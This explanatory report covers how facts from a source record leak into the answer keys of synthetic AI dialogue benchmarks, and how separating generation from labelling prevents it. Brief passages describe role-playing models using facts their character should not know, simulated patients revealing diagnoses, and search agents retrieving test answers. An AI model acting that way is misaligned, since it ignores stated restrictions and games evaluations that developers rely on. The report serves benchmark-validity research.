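# Separating scenario generation from ground-truth labelling in synthetic AI test data

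## How can the answer key of a synthetic test know too much?

Separating scenario generation from ground-truth labelling means building AI test data in two steps. The first step writes a test dialogue using a background document, such as a patient's chart. The second reads the finished dialogue without the document and writes the answers a system should give. If a single step does both, facts from the document can end up in the expected answers even though nobody in the dialogue mentions them. A system that had only the dialogue then loses marks for leaving them out.

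Developers turn to generated dialogues chiefly because they cannot get enough real ones. *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts* (Bedrick, Doğruöz and Nisioi, 2025) describes real clinical conversations as very hard to obtain, even by the standards of medical language research. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) reports that removing identities from such conversations is imperfect and costly, and that existing annotated collections of consultations contain from tens to a few hundred encounters. Other fields have the same difficulty. *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026) uses synthetic telephone calls because real fraud calls often contain private and security-sensitive material. For *MonoTODia* (2025), Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig worked with a German travel-booking company that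 had plenty of customer e-mails but no dialogues for building a chatbot.

Generation also gives developers control. They can ask for a rare disease or a dangerous edge case instead of waiting for one to turn up, and they can set the difficulty of a test. Apartsin and Aperstein add that provisional labels can come straight from the scenario behind the dialogue, so nobody has to pay an expert to read and annotate the dialogue. However, those labels may not fit the dialogue that the model then writes.

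The *source record* is the chart, e-mail, database entry or list of facts from which a test dialogue starts. *EMSDialog* (2026), for example, starts from 4,417 ambulance reports that already have labels for 43 emergency protocols, whereas the pipeline in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) first invents a filled-in record and then writes a dialogue to go with it. The *generator* is the model or process that writes the dialogue. The *transcript* is the finished text given to the *system under test*, the AI system that the benchmark scores. A *labeller*, human or machine, writes the expected answers, which make up the *answer key*, often called ground truth or gold labels in the literature.

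The generator usually has *privileged access*, meaning access to information that the system under test does not get. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a language model plays the patient. It has the complete case record and is instructed to state only facts from that record. Without the record, the simulated patient would have to make up a medical history during the consultation. Privileged access is therefore not a fault in a generator, but it becomes a fault when the labeller has it too.

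### The blood thinner

In an invented example, a patient's chart lists three medicines: warfarin, which slows blood clotting; metformin, for diabetes; and lisinopril, for high blood pressure. A generator uses this chart to write a telephone call between the patient and a nurse. The patient says she takes metformin and "the blood thinner", and neither of them mentions blood pressure. The system under test has to list the medicines the patient reports taking.

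A labeller who can see the patient's chart writes "warfarin" in the answer key. But on the call, the patient mentions only metformin and a blood thinner, which could also be apixaban or rivaroxaban. The scorer therefore marks half the answer wrong when a system reports exactly what the patient said, and gives full marks to a system that guesses warfarin.

| Answer key | Score for "metformin; a blood thinner, name not given" | Score for "metformin; warfarin" |
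|---|---|---|
| Labeller read only the transcript: metformin, unnamed blood thinner | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Labeller also read the chart: metformin, warfarin | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Labeller copied the chart: metformin, warfarin, lisinopril | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The ranking of the two systems reverses depending on what the labeller read, although the call and the systems' answers stay the same. A developer who picks the better scorer on the second key picks the system that guesses. If the patient on the next call takes apixaban, that system may well write the wrong drug into the medication list. The last row shows a cruder fault. "Warfarin" is at least a more specific version of something the patient said, but nothing in the call corresponds to lisinopril, so a system could earn that mark only by adding a drug without evidence.

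Apartsin and Aperstein give a very similar phrase as an example of what makes clinical language hard. The order "stop warfarin" may reach the patient as "don't take your blood thinner tonight", and a model has to work out which drug the speaker means. This is a fair task if the model also receives the medication list, but nobody could identify the drug from the sentence alone.

The gap between what a labeller has seen and what a transcript contains can be large. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, measured it in 45 real rehabilitation sessions, using the therapist's routine note as the reference answer. They split the notes into 862 single claims and had five language models vote on whether the session transcript supported each one. By that vote, 475 claims (55%) were unsupported. The therapists had watched the patient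 walk, measured a distance or consulted the chart, so these claims were not mistakes. But conventional scoring counts every such claim as an omission by a system that had only the recording.

One of the tested models, Qwen3-235B, recovered 64.1% of the claims that the transcript supported and 17.3% of the rest. A single recall figure, about 39% here, mixes the two and makes the model look much worse at recovering what was said than it was. When the researchers kept only the claims on which all five judges agreed, recovery of unsupported claims fell to 7.6%, so some of the 17.3% probably reflects claims that were misclassified in the vote. The 55% comes from real sessions with human notes, so it is weak evidence of how often synthetic answer keys go wrong. It also depends heavily on the kind of conversation. In rehabilitation, much of what matters is visible but never spoken, whereas Hossain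 and colleagues found that the notes in ACI-Bench, a public set of simulated consultations, follow the speech closely and contain little that is not in the transcript.

The problem also predates language models. *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2024) reports that the examination and plan sections of real notes often include material from the health-record system that nobody said aloud. MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of dialogues in which a person plays the booking assistant, had an equivalent fault years earlier. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) found labels with no basis in the preceding dialogue in 3,128 turns across 948 dialogues. Only some of these are relevant here, since the total includes typing errors and rounded times. One of the four categories, "Annotations from Database", matches the problem exactly, because the person playing the assistant had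 apparently copied in values from a database result that neither speaker mentioned. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (2021), a later correction of the same data, lists "Not Mentioned" as a separate error type.

### Three faults that share the name leakage

Researchers would call the blood-thinner fault leakage, but they use the same word for at least two other faults. In this report, *source leakage* means that the answer key contains information from the source record that is not in the transcript. The system under test may have done everything right and still be scored against a wrong answer key.

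A different fault occurs when the answer reaches the system under test during the test. This can easily happen in interactive medical tests, because the model that plays the patient often has the diagnosis and may reveal it in reply to a leading question. *STAGE-Med* (2026) audits its simulated patient with 500 probes, some of them adversarial, and counts how often a reply literally names the diagnosis, before and after a step that strips diagnostic terms. *ClinVerse* (2026) splits the patient into two simulators, and the one that talks to the doctor does not have the complete record. Systems with web access can also look the answers up. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that the strong results of such systems are partly due to answers leaking from the web. The model that grades the answers can also receive too much information. If a grader is supposed to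 check whether a medication list follows from a call but also reads the patient's chart, it will accept "warfarin" because the chart lists it, even if nobody mentioned the drug on the call.

The remaining fault arises in training: a model that trained on the test items can recall the answers without working them out. *Glasseek* (2026) separates this "internal" leakage from the "external" kind, in which an agent retrieves answers during the run. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which answer information can reach a system, four through training and one during the run. Keeping the test set private closes only one of the five. The model may still have trained on the published case reports on which the test was based.

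None of the remedies can replace the others. In the blood-thinner call, *transcript-only labelling*, in which the labeller gets the transcript and the labelling rules but not the source record, changes the expected answer to "unnamed blood thinner". If the developers then post the test online and next year's models train on it, the corrected answer is as easy to memorise as the faulty one. A new test kept on a locked server avoids that problem, but its answer key may still contain the faulty answer, "warfarin".

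Fixing one fault can make another worse. Suppose the developers worry that the simulated patient gives too much away, so they remove drug names from her replies but leave the answer key unchanged. "Metformin" becomes "my diabetes tablets", and the key now includes two names that the call does not contain. The faults can also combine. If the chart came from a published case report, a model trained on that report might produce "warfarin" from its training data, and an answer key with source leakage would count that as correct.

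### What counts as leakage depends on the claim

An answer key may contain an answer that the transcript doesn't state, as long as the test has *answerability*, meaning that the material given to the system under test is enough to reach the expected answer. In a test of diagnosis, the answer is supposed to be missing from the text. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reproduces a filter from the DiagGym project that rejects any case summary that states the diagnosis outright, since a system could copy it without reasoning. Symptoms and test results can be enough to reach a diagnosis that nobody has named, whereas "the blood thinner" in the earlier call is not enough to reach warfarin.

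Some cases are borderline. Metformin is mainly a diabetes drug, so an answer key that expects "diabetes" from the invented call rests on a reasonable inference. That inference might be appropriate in a test of clinical reasoning but not in a test of faithful note-taking, so the labelling rules have to specify whether it is allowed.

The right answer can also depend on when the system has to give it. Suppose the call continues and, at turn twelve, the patient fetches the box and reads out "warfarin". That is now the right answer for a system that writes a summary after the call. For a system that has to update the medication list live, it is right only from turn twelve onwards, because at turn five the patient has not yet named the drug. *MultiWOZ 2.2* has a category for such labels, "Early Markups", where the value appears only in a later utterance by the assistant. Steindl and colleagues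 found the same problem in generated dialogues. When one model call wrote both the dialogue and its labels, many labels contained details from the customer's e-mail that could not have been known at that point in the conversation.

*The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit treatment. It studies systems that predict the next dialogue act, meaning the function of the next turn, such as a question or a confirmation, and asks whether a system may see the correct label of an earlier turn in the same dialogue. The label is leakage if the score is meant to show that the system can handle unseen dialogues. If the score is meant to show how well the system predicts as a conversation unfolds, the system may see the label, provided it would be available at that moment. A booking assistant has a record of its own past actions, whereas the acts of people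 in a meeting are available only if someone annotates them live.

Amini and colleagues also exposed such labels on purpose. This generally raised accuracy where the next act repeated the previous one and lowered it where the act changed, so overall accuracy for two language models changed by only −0.05 to +0.04. A normal-looking overall score is therefore poor evidence that nothing has leaked. They studied labels that reach the system, not facts that reach the answer key, but an average can hide either kind of leak. In the blood-thinner table, a benchmark that averaged the careful system and the guessing one would show 75% on either of the first two keys.

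### What makes an answer key valid

An answer key is valid for a stated claim if a careful reader would reach the expected answer and have no equally good reason to give a different one. The reader must follow the labelling rules and have exactly the information that the system under test has at that moment. "Warfarin" fails because the reader could not reach it from that information. An answer that contradicts the call also fails, regardless of who wrote it or what they had read, and so does a question with two equally good answers.

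Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, apply much the same standard to benchmarks that an AI system builds automatically. An item counts as correct if it is answerable as written and its reference answer holds given the supplied material. On 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, their reviewers passed between 96% and 100% of the items. The reviewers had help from the same model that had built the benchmarks, which may have made the check more lenient than it looks.

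The phrase "for a stated claim" is needed because the same answer can be valid for one purpose and not for another. "Warfarin" is true of the patient but not supported by the call. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) asks benchmark developers to say whether their labels are about factual correctness or faithfulness to a reference text, and points out that agreement among labellers on one does not establish the other. Five labellers who had read the chart would all agree on "warfarin", but their agreement would not show that the call supports it.

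A different standard is reasonable when the aim is to test what a model already knows. The rubric in *SALUTE* (2026), a defence benchmark, requires each question to make sense without the source text, but checks the reference answer against that text. This rubric would accept "warfarin" as the reference answer for the blood-thinner call, because the chart supports it.

Invalid items are easy to mistake for hard ones. *MMGist* (2026), a study of benchmarks that combine images and text, ran 12 models on 23,250 items and found 695 that no model answered correctly. Manual checks showed that 27.8% of these, about 193, were defective because of wrong reference answers, insufficient evidence, ambiguous questions or scoring rules that marked right answers wrong. A developer who saw every careful system fail on the blood-thinner call could easily keep it, believing it was one of the hardest items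 in the set.

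## How does a pipeline keep the writing of a dialogue apart from its labelling?

Whether facts from the source record reach the answer key depends mostly on when the labels are written and what the labeller can see. Developers can choose a label before the dialogue is written, have the generator write both together, or add the label once the dialogue is finished. Only the last option lets them hide the record from the labeller.

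### Before, with or after the text

Apartsin and Aperstein describe a typical case of choosing labels before the text is written, a set of about 3,000 messages from women recovering from a caesarean section. The prompt specified how severe the problem in each message from GPT-4o-mini should be, and that severity became the label. This lets the developer control how many emergencies the set contains, but the labels still need validation because a message can turn out milder or more alarming than intended. *EMSDialog*, which takes its diagnoses from ambulance reports, tries to reduce such mismatches by revising the text. A program extracts the medical concepts from the report and the draft dialogue, and the generator has to revise the draft until no concept is missing or invented.

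Another study in the same survey produces text and labels together. GPT-4o turned structured casualty profiles into Hebrew radio traffic with static, slang and dropped passages, and wrote the correct twenty-field casualty record alongside each transcript. This makes source leakage a particular danger. If static hides a drug's dose, the model still has the dose from the profile and can easily write it into the record. Apartsin and Aperstein don't say how often this happened.

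They call labelling after the text "weaker but more flexible" than having the generator supply the labels. That is fair as a claim about control, since a developer who labels afterwards can't be sure in advance how many emergencies the set will contain, but it is less convincing as a claim about accuracy. *Generate, Annotate, and Learn* (2021) examined 100 synthetic examples for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-2 had generated each example to fit a given label. A person and two trained classifiers then labelled the examples, and the classifiers' labels matched the person's better than the original labels did. GPT-2 was weak by current standards, so the gap is probably much smaller now, but a generated text can still fail to match its instructions.

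Some pipelines combine these approaches. In *Enhancing Dialogue State Tracking Models through LLM-backed User-Agents Simulation*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a simulated customer write each utterance along with its slot values (named pieces of information, such as the area of a hotel). The utterance and the values sometimes didn't match, and the simulated agent then kept asking the same question. To stop these loops, the researchers added a separate GPT-4 call to extract the values, and regenerated the conversation whenever the results didn't match. If the extractor reads only the conversation, this check should also catch many leaked values.

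The survey's study of Hebrew discharge summaries used a simpler check, accepting a labelled passage only if its exact words occurred in the summary. In the blood-thinner call from the previous section, this check would have rejected "warfarin". It doesn't work for answers that are rephrased or inferred, such as "diabetes" inferred from "metformin", and it doesn't test when something was said. If the patient reads out "warfarin" at turn twelve, a check on the whole transcript will also accept it as a label for turn five.

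### The separated design, step by step

The developer first chooses a record, which for the blood-thinner call is the patient's chart. The developer then gives the chart an arbitrary number and prevents the labeller from opening the file that links charts to dialogues.

The generator then writes the call from the chart. It may leave facts out or make them vague, as a real patient would, and it is not asked for labels.

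Next, a program copies the speakers' words into a new file. Copying is safer than deleting because, besides the chart, the generator's instructions, its plan for the call, its written reasoning and a file name such as "warfarin-07" can all reveal the answers. Markers inside the text can reveal them too. For example, the simulators that Niu and colleagues built add codes to their replies to show what each reply is meant to do.

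A document derived from the record can also carry information past the barrier. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, describe a case in a benchmark that tests whether assistants notice needs a user has only implied. They withhold the simulated user's conversational style from the model that writes the scoring criteria, to keep it from influencing the scoring. However, that model follows a turn-by-turn plan written in another step with access to the style. Harfi and colleagues acknowledge that the style therefore shapes the pace of the conversation, but say it does not shape the criteria.

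A model labels the dialogue in a fresh call, a new request that carries over nothing from the writing. Everything in a language model's input can affect its output, so telling it to ignore a chart it has just read is much less reliable than not showing it the chart. The same model can do both jobs if the calls are separate. The labeller also needs the same rules for every transcript, covering which fields to fill in, which inferences are allowed and what to do with a drug that nobody names. If the rule is to record medicines as the patient describes them, the label here is "metformin; a blood thinner, name not given".

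Somebody has to check the labels before release. A second reader can correct mistakes using the transcript and the rules. Checking for leaked facts is a separate job because it requires comparing the labels with the chart. Whoever does it should be able to flag a label but not rewrite it, since their corrections could bring facts from the chart back into the labels.

A pipeline also needs to distinguish failed labelling calls from empty labels. *AegisVox* (2026) studies how to protect privacy in medical speech recordings without losing clinical content. In one of its tests, GPT-5.4 writes notes from a transcript and a record identifier, without seeing the list of source facts. Of 1,560 attempts, 120 never produced a valid note, and the paper treated those notes as missing instead of empty. The difference matters in an answer key because an empty medication list means that the patient reported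 taking no medication.

The table sets out what each role may see in a test like the blood-thinner call.

| Role | Source record | Transcript | Labelling rules | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Yes | Writes it | Not needed | No |
| Labeller | No | Yes | Yes | Writes it |
| Reviewer who can correct labels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor who can only flag leaked facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
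| System under test | No | Yes | The parts that define the task | No |
| Scorer | No | If needed | Yes | Yes |

The system under test needs some of the rules, such as whether to report an unnamed drug or leave it out, because it has no other way to get them.

The first column changes if the system under test has access to the record. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) test assistants that prepare for a user's next request. They build each of their 200 scenarios from a sheet of invented facts. The assistant can consult that sheet through its memory or a search tool, so an answer taken from it is fair. They hide only the fields that would reveal the test, such as the user's future needs and the facts that each need depends on.

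*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) deliberately uses the reverse arrangement. It tests whether a system can recognise from a short video clip that a speaker is manipulating information, such as by withholding part of it. The labellers get the complete source video and an independent account of what was true, while the system gets only the clip. This suits the task because a labeller often can't tell what a speaker has left out without knowing the full story. But a label can then be true even when the clip doesn't contain enough information to infer it, so the developers need separate evidence that the questions can be answered from the clip alone. Transcript-only labelling works better for questions about what somebody said than for questions about what they concealed.

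### MonoTODia

Steindl and colleagues explain why they separated writing from labelling when they turned e-mails to a German travel-booking company into dialogues between a customer and a chatbot. The e-mails ranged from a few words, such as "Namibia individual trip", to long descriptions of a family's plans. The team filtered out spam and test messages, removed personal details and translated the text into English. They then drew 1,500 e-mails for training, 150 for validation and 200 for testing, with no e-mail in more than one set.

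When a single model call both wrote and labelled the dialogue, details from the e-mail got into the labels too early, and instructions in the prompt did not reliably prevent this. Steindl and colleagues attribute the failure to the model reading the whole e-mail to write the dialogue before it labels the first utterance. They therefore split writing and labelling into two phases and withheld the e-mail from the second.

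One of their published examples shows how much information could leak from the e-mail into the labels. The e-mail is a request for the hotel Bahia Del Sol, with three departure airports, dates in October 2021 and a price limit of 750. Nobody in the dialogue mentions the dates, airports or price limit, and the hotel's name first appears in the eighth utterance, when the chatbot recommends it. A labeller who could see the e-mail might easily attach the hotel to the customer's opening request, but the published labels attach it to the recommendation.

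Labels copied from the e-mail would also have been incomplete. A booking needs dates and a destination, so Steindl and colleagues instructed the generator to invent details where an e-mail said too little. Crowd workers gave three ratings for each of 100 test dialogues, and in 34% of cases they judged that the customer gave more information in the dialogue than in the e-mail. The figure was 79% for e-mails that most raters did not consider real travel requests, often because they were too short. A labeller who reads the dialogue can include the added details.

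Both phases used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small open model that the team could run without sending customer data elsewhere. The team wrote and labelled 20 dialogues by hand, from e-mails outside all three sets, and used them to fine-tune one copy of the model for writing and another for labelling. Crowd workers labelled the 200 test dialogues.

The automatic labels agreed with the crowd's only modestly:

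| Measure | What it requires for an utterance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The two sets of labels are identical | 25.78% |
| Soft match | All the slots are right, or all the values are | 36.77% |
| Presence | Every crowd label appears among the automatic ones, which may include extras | 43.13% |

Suppose the crowd labelled an utterance with the destination Mallorca and two guests. If the model adds a four-star hotel, it fails exact match but passes presence. If it records Mallorca as the hotel's area instead of the destination, it fails exact match and presence but passes soft match, because the values are right. The paper's appendix defines soft match more loosely, requiring only one shared slot or value. The scores fit the stricter definition better. Under the looser one, any utterance with at least one crowd label that passed presence would also pass soft match, so presence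 could score higher than soft match only if a fair number of utterances had no crowd labels.

We can infer little about leakage from these scores, because some of the disagreement comes from harmless differences, such as date format, and the model had only 20 dialogues to learn from. Steindl and colleagues regard the scores as a lower bound, because they later trained the labeller on the 200 crowd-labelled dialogues before using it to label the published training and validation sets. That is plausible, but they then had no crowd-labelled dialogues left to measure the improvement. They also don't report how often leakage occurred in the single-call version or how much remained after the split. The paper is therefore good evidence that the problem occurs and that prompting didn't reliably fix it for this model, but it doesn't show how much the separation helped.

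It is also unclear from the paper whether the workers who wrote the test labels were kept from seeing the e-mails. The crowd workers who rated the quality of the dialogues did see them, because they had to judge whether the information had carried over. If the labellers saw them too, facts from the e-mails could have entered the test labels, where accuracy matters most.

Another published example suggests that material from the labelling rules can also end up in the labels. A customer asks for "somewhere warm for Christmas and New Year's Eve", and the labels exclude Germany as a destination and start the trip on 25 December 2021. Nobody in the dialogue has mentioned Germany or a year. The labelling prompt uses the exclusion of Germany to show how to write a negation, so if the model rather than a crowd worker labelled this dialogue, it probably copied from its instructions. Withholding the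 e-mail can't prevent that. Examples in labelling rules are safer if they use values that could not plausibly occur in the data, because a reviewer will then notice at once if they are copied into the labels.

### Labelling each turn or the whole transcript

A pipeline that withholds the record must still decide how much of the dialogue the labeller should see. If the patient in the blood-thinner call names warfarin only at turn twelve, a labeller that reads the whole transcript may write "warfarin" for turn five as well, although it has never seen the chart. A system that has been given only five turns is then marked down for omitting a name that hasn't come up yet, just as it would be if the label had come from the record.

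The labeller should therefore read as much of the dialogue as the system will have when it writes its output. This means the whole dialogue for a summary written after the call, but only the turns so far for a record that the system updates live. If a patient says she takes two tablets and later corrects this to one, the summary needs only the corrected dose, but the live record should show two tablets until the correction.

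Steindl and colleagues say that they labelled each utterance independently of later ones, but their printed prompt is less strict. It gives the model a dialogue to annotate and allows it to look at the current utterance and all previous ones. If the model received the full dialogue at once, as the wording suggests, only an instruction kept it from using later turns, and instructions had failed with the e-mail.

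A pipeline can prevent later turns from influencing a label by labelling each user turn before the next turn is written. *Generative Induction of Dialogue Task Schemas with Streaming Refinement and Simulated Interactions* (Finch, Josyula and Choi, 2025) simulates conversations in which a user gets help with a task such as planning a garden. The simulated user works from its own goal and the conversation so far, and the simulated agent works from a list of possible solutions and the same conversation. After each user turn, a model follows a separate instruction to fill in the user's stated preferences from the dialogue and a list of slots.

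The user's goal would often have been wrong as an answer key, even though it already has the right slots filled in. The prompts encourage short replies, so a user reveals preferences gradually. In half of the tasks, chosen at random, the pipeline also removes the ideal solution, so the user may have to compromise. The labels have to record what the user has said, which can differ from what the user wanted at the start.

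Finch and colleagues generated 1,000 dialogues for their test set, picked 300 by hand and corrected them, changing 4.3% of the slot values because of errors by the automatic labeller. This is encouraging, but the error rate in the full 1,000 could well be higher, because they chose the 300 partly to avoid degenerate dialogues.

Labelling a twenty-turn dialogue one turn at a time means processing 210 turns of text in total, because each call includes the dialogue so far. A single call for the whole dialogue processes only twenty. Labels from separate calls may also use different names for the same detail. The earlier pipeline in Finch and Choi's *Diverse and Effective Synthetic Data Generation for Adaptable Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking* (2024) reduced the reading by giving the labeller only the last two turns, partly to prevent errors from older information. But a labeller limited to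 two turns can't resolve a phrase like "the same as last time" if the answer is ten turns back. Finch and colleagues describe that pipeline's labels as noisy and its slots as inconsistent.

Harfi and colleagues also work turn by turn, but they separate writing from labelling less strictly. Before the assistant answers, a planning model writes the criteria for a good reply, using only details that the user has disclosed so far. However, the planner is also given the user's full profile and the scenario, which include details still to come, because it needs them to steer the conversation. A second model that received only the conversation could write the criteria instead, but it would not have the information about what the planner meant to test.

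Another solution is to store each fact with the point at which it becomes available. *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark of triage conversations built from health records, notes which event in the record each disclosure comes from and the first turn at which it is available. A developer can then work out the expected answer at any turn. This bookkeeping makes leakage easier to trace, but whoever does the tracing still needs access to the record.

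### How common the design is

Nobody has counted how many benchmarks separate the two steps, but in medicine the labels usually seem to come before the text or with it. Nearly all of Apartsin and Aperstein's thirteen case studies work this way, and where they add a second model, it usually audits existing labels. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* also starts from a completed record. It cites MedSynth, a collection of more than 10,000 pairs in which a model wrote the clinical note first and then the dialogue from it.

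*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025) describes a medical project that comes close to the separated design. Medically trained annotators read simulated consultations and wrote down the orders, such as prescriptions and scans, as a doctor would enter them in the health record. The test set has 100 conversations and 255 orders. However, people acted out or wrote these consultations, and the organisers rejected a larger collection written by a language model because too many of its dialogues were poor.

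*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental-health conversations, applies the same reasoning to choosing test items. Its developers selected conversations by reading what the simulated patient had said, because a fact in the patient's background description may never come up clearly within twenty turns. If the patient never mentions suicidal thoughts, for example, the conversation is of little use for testing a response to them.

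The closest examples come from customer service, in work by Steindl and colleagues and by Finch and colleagues. But here too, other pipelines build the label into the dialogue. *CompliBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot an agent breaking company rules, deliberately introduces the violations and labels them in the same pipeline. This makes sense for rare events, since a developer who waited for violations to occur by chance might find very few. The developer still has to check that the agent really broke the rule in the finished conversation.

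## What exactly does the separation guarantee, and how can it be broken?

A labeller that never sees the source record can learn about it only from the dialogue, so its labels can't contain more information about the record than the dialogue does. Information theory has an exact version of this claim, which shows what conditions a pipeline must meet for the guarantee to apply.

### The guarantee

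Let R be the source record, T the transcript and Y the label. The generator turns R into T, and the labeller turns T into Y using the same rules for every item. Suppose two calls have identical wording, but one patient's chart lists warfarin and the other's lists apixaban. The labeller receives the same request both times, so the probability of each label is the same for both calls, or p(y | t, r) = p(y | t). Y and R are then *conditionally independent* given T, which means that someone who has already read the transcript learns nothing more about the chart from the label.

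*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity tells about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information is zero if the two quantities are independent and positive otherwise. The conditional version, I(R;Y | T), measures how much information the label adds about the record once the transcript is known, and it is exactly zero under the separated design.

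The limit on the label follows from counting the same information in two orders. Together, the transcript and the label reveal what the transcript reveals plus whatever the label adds. Starting with the label instead must give the same total:

I(R;T) + I(R;Y | T) = I(R;Y) + I(R;T | Y)

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore:

I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;T)

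This result is called the data processing inequality. Suppose that half the charts for the blood-thinner calls list warfarin and half list apixaban, so that knowing the drug gives one bit of information. In a quarter of the calls, whichever drug it is, the patient reads the name from the box. In the rest, she says "the blood thinner" and gives no other hint. The transcripts then carry an average of a quarter of a bit about the drug, and labels written only from the transcripts can't carry more. Labels copied from the charts carry a full bit, so a developer who measured a full bit would know that the labeller had a source other than the transcripts.

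A low figure doesn't show that the pipeline is clean. Suppose a labeller misses every drug name that a patient reads out but copies the drug from the chart in a fifth of the other calls. Its labels carry 0.15 bits of information about the drug, which is under the limit, but all of that information came from the charts. The condition that matters is I(R;Y | T) = 0, and the limit merely follows from it.

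The condition allows the labeller to use clues, because they are in the call. For example, patients on warfarin need regular blood tests to adjust the dose, so a patient who mentions a fortnightly clotting test is more likely to be taking it. The separation doesn't determine whether the labelling rules should permit that inference.

The guarantee limits where the information in a label comes from, but it doesn't make the label correct. A labeller that respects it can still misread a sentence or miss a drug. For example, a labeller that writes "warfarin" for every blood thinner satisfies the condition, because its answer never varies with the chart. That answer is faulty in most of these calls, because nobody names the drug. For a warfarin patient, a labeller that read the chart would give the same faulty answer, so nobody could tell from a single label whether the name was leaked or guessed.

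### Hidden paths from the record to the label

The condition fails if anything besides the transcript connects a particular chart to its label. The most obvious connection is a shared context window, the text a model processes when it answers. If the chart from the writing step is still in the window, the label can depend on it. Telling the model to ignore the chart is a weak safeguard, as Steindl and colleagues found with their travel e-mails.

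Newer models are better at not using information they are supposed to ignore, but the improvement is uneven. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether a model playing a character would use facts that the character could not know. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish has to report what they said. Each scene has a twin in which only the hidden fact differs, so the rate at which a model mentions the twin's fact shows how often it would guess the hidden fact by chance. Eleven open-weight models used speech in a language unknown to the character 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech out of earshot 72 points more often. Most of the models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive, so they generally understood the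 restriction but did not follow it.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely used the hidden facts. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 almost never did, even when the prompt's format changed. But the same changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak from 0 to 21 points, so a developer who finds no leak with one prompt can't assume that another will be as safe. When Zhang gave the open-weight models only what the character could observe, their average leak fell from 61 points to zero. Zhang tested models on playing a character rather than labelling, but both tasks require a model to disregard part of its input.

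An item's identifier can leak its answer. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych, 2026) tests whether language models acting as judges can find faults in AI-written descriptions of database code. Of its 494 pairs of code and description, 380 contain one deliberate defect. The original identifiers revealed the answers because they contained a marker for "clean" if the pair was sound and the exact type of defect if it was not.

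Grynets and colleagues replaced each identifier with a hash, a code computed from material that the judge was allowed to see, and stopped sending the judge any identifiers. In the blood-thinner test, a code computed from the transcript would be safe, because it can't reveal anything that the transcript doesn't. A code computed from the chart would be riskier, because two calls written from the same chart would share it. Nobody could read "warfarin" in the code, but a labeller that received both calls could use the drug's name from one when labelling the other.

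The labeller's form can also depend on the chart. If a program builds the form from the patient's prescriptions, it will include a line for a blood-pressure drug that neither speaker mentions, and a model is quite likely to fill it in. Steindl and colleagues avoided this by using the same list of slots for every dialogue. Grynets and colleagues had a related problem with one of their 19 measures, which concerns descriptions that use different words for the same thing. The permitted answers were named after those words, so the judges could get hints from the list about what to look for. Grynets and colleagues warn that the results for that measure overstate how well the judges named the defect.

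Worked examples also give the labeller information. If a developer shows the labeller five finished calls with answers taken from charts, and one answer changes "the blood thinner" to "warfarin", the labeller will probably do the same with the next call. An example from the same patient is worse, because it can supply the fact that the call leaves out. Amini and colleagues gave two language models labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the test item. The nearest example was often an earlier turn of the same dialogue, and the models tended to copy its label whether or not it was right. Excluding the test dialogue from the pool of examples prevents this, and it caused no detectable loss of accuracy on the one collection where they report the effect.

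Rules can bring in facts from the charts even if the labeller never receives a chart or an example. Suppose a developer rewords the rules until the trial labels match the charts. The developer may end up with the rule "record an unnamed blood thinner as warfarin" because most of the trial patients took warfarin. The condition then fails for the trial charts, since the rules depend on them. It still holds for new charts, but the labels this rule produces are guesses based on other patients' prescriptions. Developers can prevent this by tuning the rules on charts that the benchmark doesn't use and comparing the trial labels with answers that a person wrote from the transcript.

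The last path is the labeller's training. If a chart comes from a published case or a widely shared database, the labeller may have been trained on it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured how much text medical models reproduce from their training data. Given a prompt of 50 tokens (word fragments), Me-LLaMA, which had additional training on MIMIC-III hospital records, reproduced a run of 30 tokens in 15.32% of cases. The figure for Llama 2, without that training, was 0.10%. Recall is probably less likely when a labeller receives an invented conversation instead of the record's own words, but a rare combination of illnesses could still trigger it.

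This is hard to rule out from outside. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of early diagnosis built from a later version of the same database, probed the models it tested for memorised text. Such a probe can catch a model that reproduces a record, but a model may have been trained on a record without reproducing it.

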